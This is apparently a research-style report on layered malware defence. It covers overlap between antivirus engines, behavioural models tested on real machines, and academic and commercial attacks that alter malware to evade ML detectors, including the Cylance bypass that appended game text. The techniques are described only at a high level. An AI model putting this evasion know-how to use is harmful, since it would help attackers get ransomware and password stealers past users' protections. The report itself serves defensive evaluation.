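A follow-up, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, dropped the six weakest engines and tried every combination of the other 26. Almost 25% of pairs and 52% of triples caught every file on every day. For a randomly chosen set of *N* engines, the chance of missing at least one file fell roughly in line with

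*(pᴺ)ᴺᐟ²*

where *p* is a constant fitted to the data. This falls much faster than the simple *pᴺ* that the team had tried first. They had no firm explanation for the fit and hadn't checked it on other data.

In the same data, 14 of the 26 engines missed the same file on at least one day. Sixteen of the engines failed in less than 1% of tests and the other ten in less than 10%. Even at those upper limits, if the engines' errors were independent, 14 of them would miss the same file in fewer than one in a billion repetitions of the whole experiment.

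Misses also overlap in ordinary pairs of engines. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, found that adding a second engine cut the average miss rate about tenfold. The gain stayed near tenfold as they removed the 11 worst engines one by one. Each of the remaining 15 had a miss rate below 1%, so if their errors were independent, a second engine should have cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Joint misses were at least about ten times as common as independence predicts. The gain did pass a hundredfold in still smaller groups of very good engines.

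Perfect pairs are weaker evidence of diversity than they seem. Two engines that each fail 0.2% of 47,970 tests, the most run on any engine, would share only about 0.2 misses on average by chance. Many pairs of good engines would therefore have no shared misses even if their errors were merely independent.

### Why a good score can add little

Joint misses are common because some files are harder to detect than others. Bishop and colleagues measure a file's difficulty as the share of tests in which the engines missed it. For two engines drawn at random from a large pool,

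*P(both miss) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty*

The squared term is what independence predicts. The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every file is equally hard.

A layer's score on all malware overstates its value in a pipeline because it includes the easy files that earlier layers have already stopped. Suppose that each engine misses 5% of 1,000 malicious files on average. If all the files are equally hard, the first engine misses 50 and the second misses 2.5 of those. But if every engine catches 900 of the files and has an even chance of missing each of the other 100, the first still misses 50, the second misses 25 of those, and a third misses 12.5 of those. Every engine scores 95% when tested alone, but the later ones catch only half of the files that reach them.

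The honeypot collection looked more like the second case. At least three quarters of the files almost never got past the ten best engines, but the hardest files did so in half of the tests or more.

For two different kinds of layer, the formula becomes

*P(both miss) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance*

The covariance is positive when the same files are hard for both layers. If a behaviour monitor misses 20% of files regardless of how hard they are for signatures, the covariance is zero. In the example, that monitor would miss 10 of the 50 files the first engine missed. It detects 80% of files on its own, but it catches more of those 50 than two extra signature engines that detect 95% each. How much a new layer's misses overlap with those of earlier layers can therefore matter more than the number of layers.

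Timing can provide some of this diversity. Vendors write signatures at different speeds, so a computer with two engines is exposed only until the faster vendor responds. Engines can also lose detections. One engine in the 2009 study stopped detecting 586 files it had detected earlier, and Gashi and colleagues suspect that vendors sometimes delete signatures that cause false alarms.

The collection contained no harmless files, so none of the three studies could count false alarms. The 2012 analysis did test the common practice of limiting them by acting only when a majority of engines agree. Under that rule, the share of triples that caught everything fell from 52% to less than 5%.

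These data are old, and the 1,599 files are less varied than their number suggests. The honeypots captured 1,054 of them only once, probably because the malware rewrote itself each time it spread, and those files belonged to just 81 families. VirusTotal also shares poorly detected files with all the vendors, so the experiment may have helped the engines detect files they had missed. The exact ratios may not hold for current products, though the reason for the overlap doesn't depend on the year.

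### Following an attack through different kinds of layer

Researchers can compare antivirus engines by giving each one the same file. Comparing an antivirus engine with a spam filter is harder, because one examines files and the other examines emails. Boggs, Du and Stolfo (2014) solved this problem in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* by keeping all the traces of an attack together. They studied drive-by downloads, in which a web page infects a visitor's computer without the visitor knowingly installing anything.

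The team received about a million spam emails a day and had 160 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines visit the links. If a new program file appeared on a machine, they counted it as an attack and stored the email, web addresses, network traffic and file as one record. They could then test a spam filter, a reputation system for web addresses, a network intrusion detector and antivirus engines on the same attack. They compared more than 40 products and added a further layer based on a study of how often people clicked on the emails.

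This gives a list of detected attacks for every product, and the lists can show what a purchase would add:

*caught by A or B = caught by A + caught by B − caught by both*

Boggs and colleagues describe two hypothetical firewalls with similar detection rates. One catches attacks that the company's other products miss, while the other mostly catches attacks that those products already catch. An ordinary product review would rate the two firewalls equally.

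*Towards Practical Measures of Security* describes an experiment of the same design and reports that some layers were redundant and others complementary. The data come from spring 2012, according to Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics*, and only a handful of the sites in each day's spam actively served malware. The measurements are more dated than the method, which is still useful because few other experiments follow a single attack from the email to the infected machine, and a buyer needs that kind of record to know how much two products overlap.

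### Behaviour in a sandbox and on a real computer

The antivirus test suggests that running a file is a very effective last check. Research on behavioural models had suggested the same, with detection rates of about 95% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those studies trained and tested their models on sandbox traces, which list the actions a program performed in a sandbox, such as creating files or starting other programs. An antivirus product, however, has to judge what the program does on a user's laptop.

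Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested three such models on traces from real computers. An antivirus vendor had recorded nearly a million traces on customers' Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. It recorded only the programs, about 26,000 in total, that its earlier layers, such as blocklists, signatures and static models, had failed to classify as either malicious or harmless. Most of these programs were harmless, and about 900 were malware.

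| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

The last two rows give the result for the best of the three model designs, as a percentage of roughly 400 malicious programs in the test set. Nobody had altered these programs to fool the models.

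Suppose a pipeline's static layers stop 95% of 10,000 malicious programs and pass the other 500 to the behavioural model. If the model caught 95% of those, 25 would get through. If it caught 49%, 255 would get through, and if it caught 17%, 415 would. The pipeline as a whole still stops more than 95% of the programs in every case, so its overall detection rate would barely show that the last layer had almost stopped working.

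#### Harder programs reach the last layer

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of the earlier layers directly. They kept the same model and sandbox traces but changed the mix of malware families in the test to match that on real computers. Detection fell from 93% to 63%. Malware that belonged to no known family made up 24% of the malicious programs on real computers and 5% of those in the sandbox collection. The model caught only 38% of this malware even in a sandbox.

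Earlier studies often made the task even easier by discarding borderline files, on which antivirus engines disagree. On real computers, such files made up 28% of the test programs. When the team discarded them too, the detection rate of the model trained on real traces rose from about 50% to 67%.

The harmless programs that reach the last layer are also harder to tell apart from malware. Many of them were updates to Microsoft's own antivirus software, which, like malware, make sensitive changes to a computer. The model gave them suspicion scores about two and a half times the average for harmless traces. Programs like these make it harder to keep false alarms within the 1% limit.

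Borderline programs also cause errors in training. The training set included 19 programs from Roblox, a legitimate game platform, and 6 of them were labeled malware because more than five antivirus engines had flagged them. The model then treated other Roblox programs as suspicious.

#### Sandboxes teach the wrong lessons

A sandbox leaves artefacts in the traces it records. In one of the two commercial sandboxes, a file whose name referred to Spotify appeared in 3% of the training samples, all of them malware, but in only 0.2% of the samples from real computers, none of them malware. The team found more than 100 such artefacts, which seem to come from each sandbox's settings and preinstalled programs. A model that relies on them will do well on traces from the same sandbox but badly on traces from elsewhere.

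Sandbox evasion misleads the model in another way. Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops early, so very short traces are a good sign of malware in a sandbox but not on real computers, where the malware has no sandbox to hide from.

Programs also behave more variably on real computers than in a sandbox. Kaya and colleagues measured how much traces of the WannaCry ransomware differed, with higher numbers meaning less similarity. The average difference was 0.11 or 0.16 within a sandbox, 0.44 between real computers, and 0.50 to 0.67 between a sandbox and a real computer. Harmless programs vary too. On real computers, the Roblox launcher either downloaded game files or started a game, depending on what the user did. The launcher never started a game in either sandbox, and in one it wrote a log file and stopped.

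Attempts to fix the models helped only a little. Training the model on a more realistic mix of malware and rewarding it for treating different traces of the same program alike raised detection from 17% to 22%. Similar changes raised the 49% rate to 52%. The team also tried a tool that sets aside unfamiliar traces for which the model's classification is unreliable. When they tuned it to reject 10% of sandbox traces, it rejected 53% of the malware traces and 39% of the harmless traces from real computers. The model caught only 24% of the remaining malware.

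More data from real computers would probably help, but perhaps not enough. In one experiment, detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as the team used a quarter, half and all of their training data. Vendors have far more than 500 malicious training programs, so their models may do better than these.

Other choices in the study make the results look better than a product's would. The team used the test set to select the best versions of each model, because they had too little malware for a separate validation set. The models also classified each program only after it had finished running, by which time ransomware would have encrypted the files.

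The gap between these results and the 93% to 98% in the antivirus table is smaller than it looks, because the two experiments measured different things. The 2026 test ran whole products, including their servers and any means of undoing damage, against common malware at least a month old. The 49% comes from a single research model tested on programs that a working product had failed to classify, using traces from their first day in circulation. The antivirus test is the better guide to how a criminal would fare with last month's ransomware, but the 49% is probably closer for a newly built program like the one in the fake invoice.

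### When the attacker picks the file

The honeypot figures are averages, and an attacker who can test files in advance can look for the exceptions. A random file from 2008 had very little chance of getting past 14 engines, but an attacker who found one that did could send it to every target, and all 14 would miss it each time. Testing is also risky, because an attacker who used VirusTotal would be giving the file to the vendors.

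One technique can also weaken several layers at once. Disguising a program's code hides the bytes that both signatures and static classifiers examine. Boggs and colleagues expect layers such as spam filters and domain reputation to start failing when an attacker writes to a chosen victim and uses a new web address. Their experiment covered only untargeted spam, so it did not test this prediction, but the prediction is plausible because both layers depend on having seen something similar before. Attacks developed against research models have also worked on some commercial antivirus products, which suggests that the products share some weaknesses.

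Adaptation doesn't always increase the overlap, as the alterations that misled a classifier but set off a signature showed.

Malware that stays inactive in a sandbox leaves only a short trace. If the vendor trains its behavioural model on such traces, sandbox evasion can also weaken that later layer, even if the attacker knows nothing about it.

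## Attacks on research models tried against commercial antivirus

The antivirus tests described so far used unaltered malware. Several academic teams have altered malware to fool a research model and then tried the same attack on commercial products. The attack's success rate usually falls, in one case from above 97% to 13%. The products' other layers of defense are one possible reason, but a fall that large can also happen when the target has no other layers.

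### Three attacks and their targets

The studies share a small set of research models. MalConv is a neural network that takes a file's raw bytes as input. EMBER is a decision-tree model that uses about 2,350 measurements of a file. MalGraph and Magic use a map of the routes execution can take through a program.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents MalGuise, which rearranges small parts of a program's code without changing what the program does. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses trial and error to learn which small changes to a file help it evade detection, then removes the unnecessary ones. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) introduces GAMMA, which adds content from harmless programs to parts of a malicious file that never run.

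| Attack | Success on research models | Success on products | Files (models; products) | Did the altered files still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGuise | MalGraph 97%, MalConv 98%, Magic 99% | Kaspersky 13%, ClamAV 32%, Comodo 36%, McAfee 52%, Microsoft Defender ATP 75% | 10,000; 1,000 | Over 91% in a sample of those that evaded the models; no check reported for those that evaded products |
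| MAB-Malware | EMBER 74%, MalConv 98% | Three unnamed products, 32% to 48% | 5,000; 1,000 | The attack includes a check of each file's behaviour |
| GAMMA | Decision-tree model 85%, MalConv 94% | Nine unnamed products, 13% to 75% | 500; 200 | The team did not run them and relied on the design of the changes |

The percentages count only files that the target detected before alteration. The GAMMA study gives detection rates before and after the attack, so its row shows the approximate share of detections lost. The MalGuise row uses models set to a 1% false positive rate and the version of the attack that the team tuned for MalConv and the antivirus products.

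*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found a similar spread when it tried several attack tools on EMBER and on the 70 engines then available through VirusTotal. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, but some other engines missed altered files fairly consistently.

### Why success falls

Song and colleagues tested whether a product's other layers would stop altered files. They altered 30 ransomware files and ran them on machines protected by each of their three products. Two products blocked the files. Behaviour monitoring in the offline version of the third missed all 30, and the ransomware encrypted the machine's files and displayed its demands. The online version, which relies heavily on the vendor's servers, detected all 30. The success rates of 32% to 48% in the table are for the products' static scanners alone.

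Evasion rates can also fall because the attack failed to transfer. Over 80% of the files that Song and colleagues made to evade EMBER or MalConv also evaded the other model, but fewer than 7% transferred between the models and the commercial products. When the team attacked the products directly, 32% to 48% of files evaded detection. Both results came from the same static scanners, so cloud checks and behaviour monitoring can't explain the difference. A researcher who tested only the transferred files might have greatly overestimated the products' resistance.

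An attack sometimes fails because the target uses different features. *PhantomCall* (2026), which presents a successor to MalGuise, also reran MalGuise on malware from 2025. MalGuise succeeded on 82% to 100% of files against MalGraph and MalConv, but on fewer than 2% against a third research model. The third model uses only a program's functions and the calls between them, which MalGuise does not change. The new attack adds functions and calls, and its best version succeeded on 85% to 97% of files against that model. MalGuise's success rate varied this much even though none of the tests included a signature, sandbox or cloud service.

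Antivirus products also have weaknesses that research models lack. Ling and colleagues tried a reduced version of MalGuise that divided up the code but added no filler instructions. It succeeded on fewer than 5% of files against each of the three research models, but kept at least 90% of the full attack's success against McAfee, Comodo and ClamAV. Most of the evasion of those three products therefore didn't depend on the filler instructions, which the attack relied on to fool the models.

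ClamAV is an open-source scanner that reports malware when a file matches one of its signatures, and the altered files probably evaded it by breaking those matches. Ling and colleagues examined one altered copy of the WannaCry ransomware and found that ClamAV had recognised the original by an exact fingerprint of its code section. A single alteration changed the fingerprint, so the file no longer matched. The 32% success rate against ClamAV reflects real evasion, but it measures how easily signatures break and is little evidence about machine learning.

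Song and colleagues found the same fragility in the antivirus products they tested. Changing one byte got 33 files past one product, 32 past another and 3 past the third, whereas EMBER was not vulnerable to such small changes. They suspect that vendors accept this weakness because simple features give fast verdicts with few false alarms, and because other layers may catch the file when it runs.

### What a high success rate can hide

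Some of the files that evade a detector after an attack would have evaded it without the attack. At the threshold used in the GAMMA experiments, MalConv detected only 69% of unaltered malware, and after the strongest attack it detected 4%. Attributing a 96% evasion rate to the attack would include the nearly one-third of files that MalConv had already missed. One of the nine commercial products detected 67% of files before the attack and 16.5% after it, so the attack reduced its detections by about 75%.

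Even when a product detected the original file and missed the modified one, the attack's careful choice of what to add may not explain the evasion. The GAMMA team also tested a control that added 50 kilobytes of random data to each file. The table gives the detection rates for three of the products.

| Product | Unaltered malware | With random data | After GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 93.5% | 85.5% | 30.5% |
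| AV3 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| AV7 | 83.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

GAMMA clearly exposed a weakness in AV1 that random data did not. It did hardly better than random data against AV3 and AV7, which may have relied on fingerprints or simple file properties that almost any addition would change. The control is imperfect because GAMMA often added several hundred kilobytes, and a larger random addition might have had more effect.

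A high evasion rate may also come from testing a product with some of its layers missing. Song and colleagues used free versions at their default settings and simulated the internet so that the malware could not infect other machines, which also cut the products off from their vendors' servers. Ling and colleagues installed their five products on a separate machine and report how the products classified the files, but not what happened when altered files ran under their protection. They leave attacks on behavioural detection to future work. GAMMA doesn't attack behavioural detection either, since its changes don't affect how a program runs.

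An altered file may evade detection because the alteration broke it. Song and colleagues found that single changes made with an earlier attack toolkit, Gym-Malware, broke 63% of files, while their own changes broke fewer than 4%. Ling and colleagues took a tenth of the files that had evaded each research model, ran them in a sandbox, and compared the sequence of system functions that each file called with the original's sequence. Over 91% matched within a cutoff based on how much two runs of the same unaltered file differed, since malware's behavior varies from run to run.

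For MalGraph, multiplying the 97.5% success rate by the 91.8% of files that still worked gives about 89.5%. The same correction would lower the Microsoft figure from 75% to roughly 69% if files that evade the product break as often as files that evade the models, which nobody has shown. The sandbox test can also overcount working files, because malware that stays inactive in a sandbox produces nearly the same short record whether or not the alteration has damaged it.

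### What VirusTotal's scanners leave out

Many researchers use VirusTotal because one upload returns verdicts from dozens of engines. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* calls using the service for antivirus testing a "bad idea". VirusTotal runs command-line versions of the engines, which may behave differently from the desktop products. A desktop product may also monitor behaviour and include a personal firewall, and a VirusTotal verdict doesn't show what those layers would have done.

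The missing layers suggest that VirusTotal results understate a product's protection, but other differences have the opposite effect. The site includes scanners designed for the edge of a company's network, where vendors can use more aggressive settings because users notice fewer of the false alarms. According to another VirusTotal help page, vendors very often configure their engines specially for the site, with stronger heuristics, a connection to cloud services or signatures still in testing. An engine there may therefore catch a file that the product on someone's laptop would miss. Some engines on the site use a cloud layer, but others may not.

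The site's detection count is also hard to interpret. In the GAMMA experiment, an average of 46.6 of the 70 engines detected each unaltered file. The number fell to 40.8 with random data and 34.5 after the attack. That last figure is about half of the engines, but it doesn't measure an attacker's chance of infecting a typical computer, because most computers have one main antivirus product, popular products protect far more machines than obscure ones, and some engines share technology or tend to miss the same files, so their results aren't independent.

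Testing on VirusTotal can also change the products being tested because, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, vendors use the shared results to improve their systems. Song and colleagues avoided the site because vendors might retrain their models on the altered files, and Ling and colleagues did so on VirusTotal's advice. The site is still useful for showing that some engines react to an alteration and others don't, especially if researchers scan the original, a randomly changed copy and the attack file at about the same time.

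### The 2019 evasion competition

The Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition invited the public to attack malware detection models. The security companies Endgame and VMRay and the testing firm MRG Effitas launched it at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2019 (Endgame, 2019). Entrants received 50 malicious Windows files and full access to three models: MalConv, a variant of MalConv that counts only evidence of malice, and EMBER. Each file earned one point for every model it evaded, for a maximum score of 150. An altered file counted only if it showed the same signs of malicious behaviour in a sandbox as the original.

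Endgame called the models in its *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* "naked" and unfit for production. They had no allowlists or blocklists, and their training sets were small by commercial standards. Endgame had also lowered the thresholds until every model detected all 50 original files. This made evasion harder, but it also made two of the models unusable as antivirus software. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) found that MalConv and its variant flagged between 56% and 88% of the files in a clean copy of Windows, while EMBER flagged none.

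According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, about 70 people registered and 11 got at least one file past a model. The winner reached 150 points on 28 August, a few hours before another entrant. Ceschin and colleagues, who came second, hid each malicious file inside a new program and added material from harmless ones.

They then submitted the original and altered files to VirusTotal. For each of the 50 files, a smaller share of engines detected the altered version than the original, and for some files the share fell by almost half. The attack had succeeded on every file against every model in the contest, but it still left many of the VirusTotal detections in place. The experiment can't show how much the engines' models contributed and how much their signatures did, and it didn't include the layers that a desktop product would add.

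MRG Effitas reports that, in the organisers' tests, adding data to the end of a file rarely stopped ordinary antivirus engines from detecting it, because their signatures still matched other parts of the file. Adding new sections evaded detection more often. MRG Effitas suspects that some engines save time by checking simple properties, such as the number of sections, before they try their signatures. Some commercial machine-learning engines also missed these files, apparently because the added sections came from harmless programs.

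Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs. MRG Effitas calls it the leading technique against static signatures. But when Ceschin and colleagues packed a sample of malware with UPX, a common packing tool, the EMBER model's detection rate rose from 67% to 88%. A signature layer and a model can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses even when the attacker changes the file. However, the model also raises more false alarms, because legitimate software uses packers too.

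Altering malware can give defenders something new to detect. Ceschin and colleagues' research group, SECRET (2020), noticed that putting different malware into the same outer program and adding the same text made the files resemble one another. A vendor could group such files and block them together. This would probably work best against an attacker who altered every file in a large campaign the same way.

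More careful alterations are harder to catch this way. Ling and colleagues tested a related defence that compared each file altered by MalGuise with a database containing the originals. At a 1% false positive rate, 50% to 74% of the altered files got past it, depending on the comparison method. They also wrote two rules to detect traces of MalGuise, which together caught 68% of the altered files but flagged 3% of harmless ones, too many for most antivirus products. *PhantomCall* reports rules that caught all of its altered files but also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless ones.

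### Kaspersky's attack on its own model

Vendors can test attacks with knowledge that outsiders lack, and Kaspersky has done so on one of its own neural networks. In the setup its researchers studied, the customer's computer measures a file's features and sends them to the company's servers, where the model classifies the file. An attacker can therefore study the measurements on their own computer without having the model. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that this knowledge was enough for the researchers to get most of their altered malware past the model.

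The result applies to one model. Kaspersky's *How to confuse antimalware neural networks. Adversarial attacks and protection* explains that the company also has models that analyse sandbox records, system events and the behaviour of running programs. Adding harmless data to a file would hardly affect the models that use its behaviour. MalGuise's 13% success rate against a Kaspersky product is consistent with this, but it used a different attack and different files, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the surrounding layers contributed.

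Kaspersky has practical reasons to rely on those layers. Its *Artificial intelligence* describes such weaknesses as harder to fix than ordinary software bugs and says that no universal protection exists yet. ESET, another antivirus vendor, drew a similar lesson from the 2019 competition, in which its chief product officer provisionally scored 133 points. Its *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* argues that attackers who get past a model "can't get far when other layers are also in place". ESET sells those layers and gives no figures for how many altered files they stop. The claim is plausible for many products, but the ransomware that defeated one product offline shows that it holds only when the layers are available.

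### What a sound comparison would need

A sound test would first run the unaltered malware against the complete product and keep only the files that the product stops. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that the organiser of the second competition similarly chose files that all three models detected. The researchers would then make two altered copies of each file, one with the attack and one with random changes of similar size, and run both on an unprotected machine to confirm that they still do harm. This check has to cover the files that evade the product, because files that evade a research model may break at a different rate.

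The working copies would next run on machines with the product's normal settings, cloud connection and behaviour monitoring. For each file, the researchers would record which layer acted and whether it did so before the harm was done. The success rate would then be

*success rate = files that now achieve their goal ÷ files that the product stopped before alteration*

Results by layer would show where the attack failed. For example, if the static scanner stops 500 of 1,000 altered files, the cloud check stops 400 more and behaviour monitoring stops another 80, then 20 files succeed, or 2%. The success rate would also be 2% if the static scanner stopped 980 files and the later layers stopped none. The difference matters to a company whose laptops often work offline, because the cloud check needs a connection. *LLMalMorph* (2025), a study of malware rewritten by language models, separates antivirus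 detection, evasion of research classifiers and preserved function, but these measures don't show which layer of a product caught a file.

Testing with the cloud connected creates two problems. Live malware can attack other people's computers, so researchers have to block its connections while still letting the antivirus product reach its vendor. The product may also send the first altered file to the vendor, which then issues a signature that stops the rest. This would be a real defence against a mass campaign, but the overall results would understate the danger to the first victim. Researchers could distinguish protection of the first victim from protection of later ones by recording the order and time of every test.

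The number of files matters too, especially when none gets through. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest true success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

*1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ*

For the 30 ransomware files that the online product detected, this is about 9.5%. Showing that fewer than 1% succeed would take about 300 files with no successes, and more if many of them came from the same malware family.

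## The 2019 Cylance bypass

In July 2019, a month before the evasion competition opened, the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had got most of its test malware past Cylance, a commercial antivirus product, by adding the same text from a video game to every file. Cylance, whose maker BlackBerry had bought earlier that year, relied far more on a machine-learning model than most of its competitors did.

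SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the researchers chose Cylance because Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, wanted to test the idea of defence by AI alone, and because the product was well known and easy to download. He thought products from Symantec and Trend Micro were less exposed because they relied less on their models. Cylance was therefore one of the products most likely to be bypassed by fooling the model alone.

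### How text from a game changed the score

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Cylance's engine computed about 7,000 features of a Windows program, and a neural network turned them into a score from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). Many of the features depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of text, which are easy to add because the program doesn't have to use them.

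After the network classified a file, a second mechanism compared it with a list of a few dozen families of programs. If the file closely resembled one of them, the engine could replace the network's verdict with "trusted" or "malicious". The researchers guessed that Cylance's engineers had added the list to correct mistakes quickly without retraining the network. One entry was for a popular online game, which had presumably set off false alarms.

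Disguising malware well enough to match a trusted entry seemed hopeless, because the comparison used thousands of features. But the researchers reasoned from the list that if the engineers had later retrained the network to recognise the game as harmless, it might have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that any file was harmless. When they added the game's text to a copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, its score rose from −852 to +999.

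Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes the flaw as trusted programs overriding the engine's conclusion. In Skylight's more detailed account, the exception list only pointed to the weakness, and the bypass worked because the network itself had learned to score the game favorably. If that is right, deleting the game from the list would not have fixed the problem.

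The analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week. The model ran on the customer's own computer, so the researchers could score as many files as they liked in private, without the limits that slow probing on a site like Facebook. Once they had the text, they could reuse it on almost any malicious program with almost no extra work.

### What the published figures count

The reported success rates come from Skylight, Vice, SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, and the CERT Coordination Center's notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The CERT Coordination Center is an American centre that publishes warnings about software flaws.

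| Success rate | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Skylight Cyber | The ten leading malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security |
| "Over 83%" or about 84% | SecurityWeek; Vice | 384 malicious files from online collections, apparently with the text added once |
| 88.54%, or "close to 90%" | Skylight Cyber | The same 384 files with the text added more than once |
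| About 85% | CERT Coordination Center | The reported share of malicious files, probably a rounded version of Skylight's results |
| 50% | BlackBerry Cylance, quoted by the CERT Coordination Center | The company's internal tests, with no details of the files or method |

The figures for the 384 files are compatible. "Over 83%" and "about 84%" both fit 321 or 322 files, and 88.54% is 340 files. The average score rose from about −920 before the change to about 630 after it, and to 750 with repeated text.

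At most 8% of the files could have started with a score of zero or above and evaded Cylance without any added text, because the average starting score was −920 and the minimum possible score was −1,000.

The 50% figure is harder to interpret because BlackBerry Cylance may have used different malware, added the text only once or counted detections by other components. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Even at 50%, a criminal who tried the trick on four malicious programs would have about a 94% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes were independent.

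### One component or the whole product

BlackBerry Cylance replied within days that the technique was not a universal bypass, but got past "one of the anti-malware components" in certain circumstances. The company pointed out that its enterprise product, CylancePROTECT, also had memory defence, script control and device control, and that it sold an EDR product and a managed service in which its staff looked for attacks.

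Besides reading scores, the researchers ran altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance to see whether the product would stop the files once they started to act, and it didn't. For those files, the attack got past every layer that was active on the machine. But Skylight didn't publish how many files it ran or which protections it had switched on, so the 84% and 88.54% remain component evasion rates.

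It is also unclear which edition the researchers ran. Vice names CylancePROTECT, but in September 2019 Skylight Cyber asked readers with the enterprise edition to check whether the company had fixed the bypass, which suggests that the researchers had only the home edition by then. According to BlackBerry, the home edition doesn't include the device, memory, script and application controls. If Skylight used that edition in July, its test shows that home users had no effective second layer, but not how well a company with memory defence turned on was protected.

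Some of the protections that BlackBerry Cylance listed were not relevant to the altered files, which were ordinary Windows programs. Script control deals with scripts, and device control deals with hardware such as USB drives. Memory defence and EDR had a better chance of stopping the files. The product also contained signatures and hand-written rules, but Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the AI took precedence over them.

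There are no public figures on how many customers had the other layers running in 2019. Later documentation suggests how a customer could own a layer without using it. BlackBerry's *Default configuration settings for a new Cylance Endpoint Security tenant* lists three ready-made policies. In the first, memory protection, script control and automatic quarantine are all off. The second turns them on, but memory protection mostly raises alerts or ignores events, and only the third policy blocks some of them. The EDR product is off in all three. BlackBerry's *Configuring a new Cylance Endpoint Security tenant* explains that new computers start with the first policy so that administrators can observe detections and set up exceptions. A company that never switched to another policy would have relied on a model that could detect malware but not quarantine it automatically.

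BlackBerry Cylance was therefore right that its products included other layers of protection besides the model. But it published no test in which another layer stopped one of the altered files, and Skylight did not publish a test with all the layers running. Nobody outside the company can say what share of the 384 files would have caused damage on a computer with every layer active.

### The fix and the retest

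Skylight published its findings without warning Cylance first, because it did not regard the bypass as an ordinary software vulnerability. Ashkenazy expected a proper repair to take a while. He told SearchSecurity that a quick fix could block the particular text, but attackers would easily get around it. To remove the bias, Cylance would have to depend less on text, retrain the model and check it thoroughly. He told Vice that the preference for games was there to prevent false alarms, so removing it might bring them back. Permeh thought retraining would not take long.

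The company announced a three-part fix on 21 July, three days after the disclosure. It changed the feature-extraction software to detect manipulation and prevent it from affecting the score. It also changed the model to detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. These changes went further than blocking the game's text, but the company did not report how they affected false alarms or the detection of unaltered malware.

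The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the game text from working and make similar tricks harder to find. It doubted that the fix would stop them all, since the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more than images do. GAMMA's results against commercial products, published the following year, supported the centre's view.

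The centre advised customers to have a mail server, web proxy or network intrusion detector check files as well. It told developers to keep using signatures and rules, and to test their models with public attack tools. The advice to customers is more robust, because a mail server can reject a file before Cylance scores it, while a signature inside the product helps only if the product acts on it when the model rates the file as safe.

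By the end of July, BlackBerry Cylance had told the centre that the problem was fully fixed. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. BlackBerry Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the enterprise edition, but Skylight could not verify this.

BlackBerry Cylance also asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to examine the latest version of CylancePROTECT. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and some others. According to BlackBerry Cylance's announcement, the product's machine-learning features detected every variation. The announcement doesn't give the number of files, describe the additional techniques or mention false alarms. The result is good evidence that the original trick no longer worked on that version, but much weaker evidence that new tricks would fail, because an attacker would keep searching after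 the first few failed.

### Adding suspicion and cancelling it

Whether the model's "harmless" verdict was final matters more than whether the bypass worked on 50% or 88.5% of files. Suppose a product's other layers would stop 80% of the altered files that get past its model. If those layers can still block files, an evasion rate of 88.5% against the model becomes 17.7% against the whole product. If the model's verdict overrides theirs, every altered file that gets past the model also gets past the product, so the rate is 50% even by the company's own figure.

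An attacker therefore gains much less from fooling a component that can only add suspicion than from fooling one that can cancel it. Fooling the first kind removes only that component's own contribution, while fooling the second also removes the contributions of the layers it overrules, however good they are.

Cylance's design let one signal override another in several places. Inside the network, the game's text outweighed the evidence of malice. The exception list could replace the network's score, and the network took precedence over signatures and rules. Engineers make these choices because each can reduce false alarms. A more cautious design would let an "allow" verdict cancel only the kind of alarm it was meant to correct. A game flagged by a static model could then start, while memory defence and behaviour monitoring still applied to it.

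### Models that count only evidence of malice

Designers can also prevent cancellation inside the model. Shortly after Skylight's announcement, Microsoft described its use of monotonic models, in which added content can never make a file look less malicious:

*malice score (file + added content) ≥ malice score (file)*

Microsoft's first models of this kind used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. For example, if a program has two suspicious features with weights of 3 and 4, and the alarm threshold is 5, its total is 7 and the model detects it. If text from a game has a weight of −9, adding it lowers the total to −2 and the program evades detection. A monotonic model has no negative weights, so the text would have a weight of zero and the total would stay at 7.

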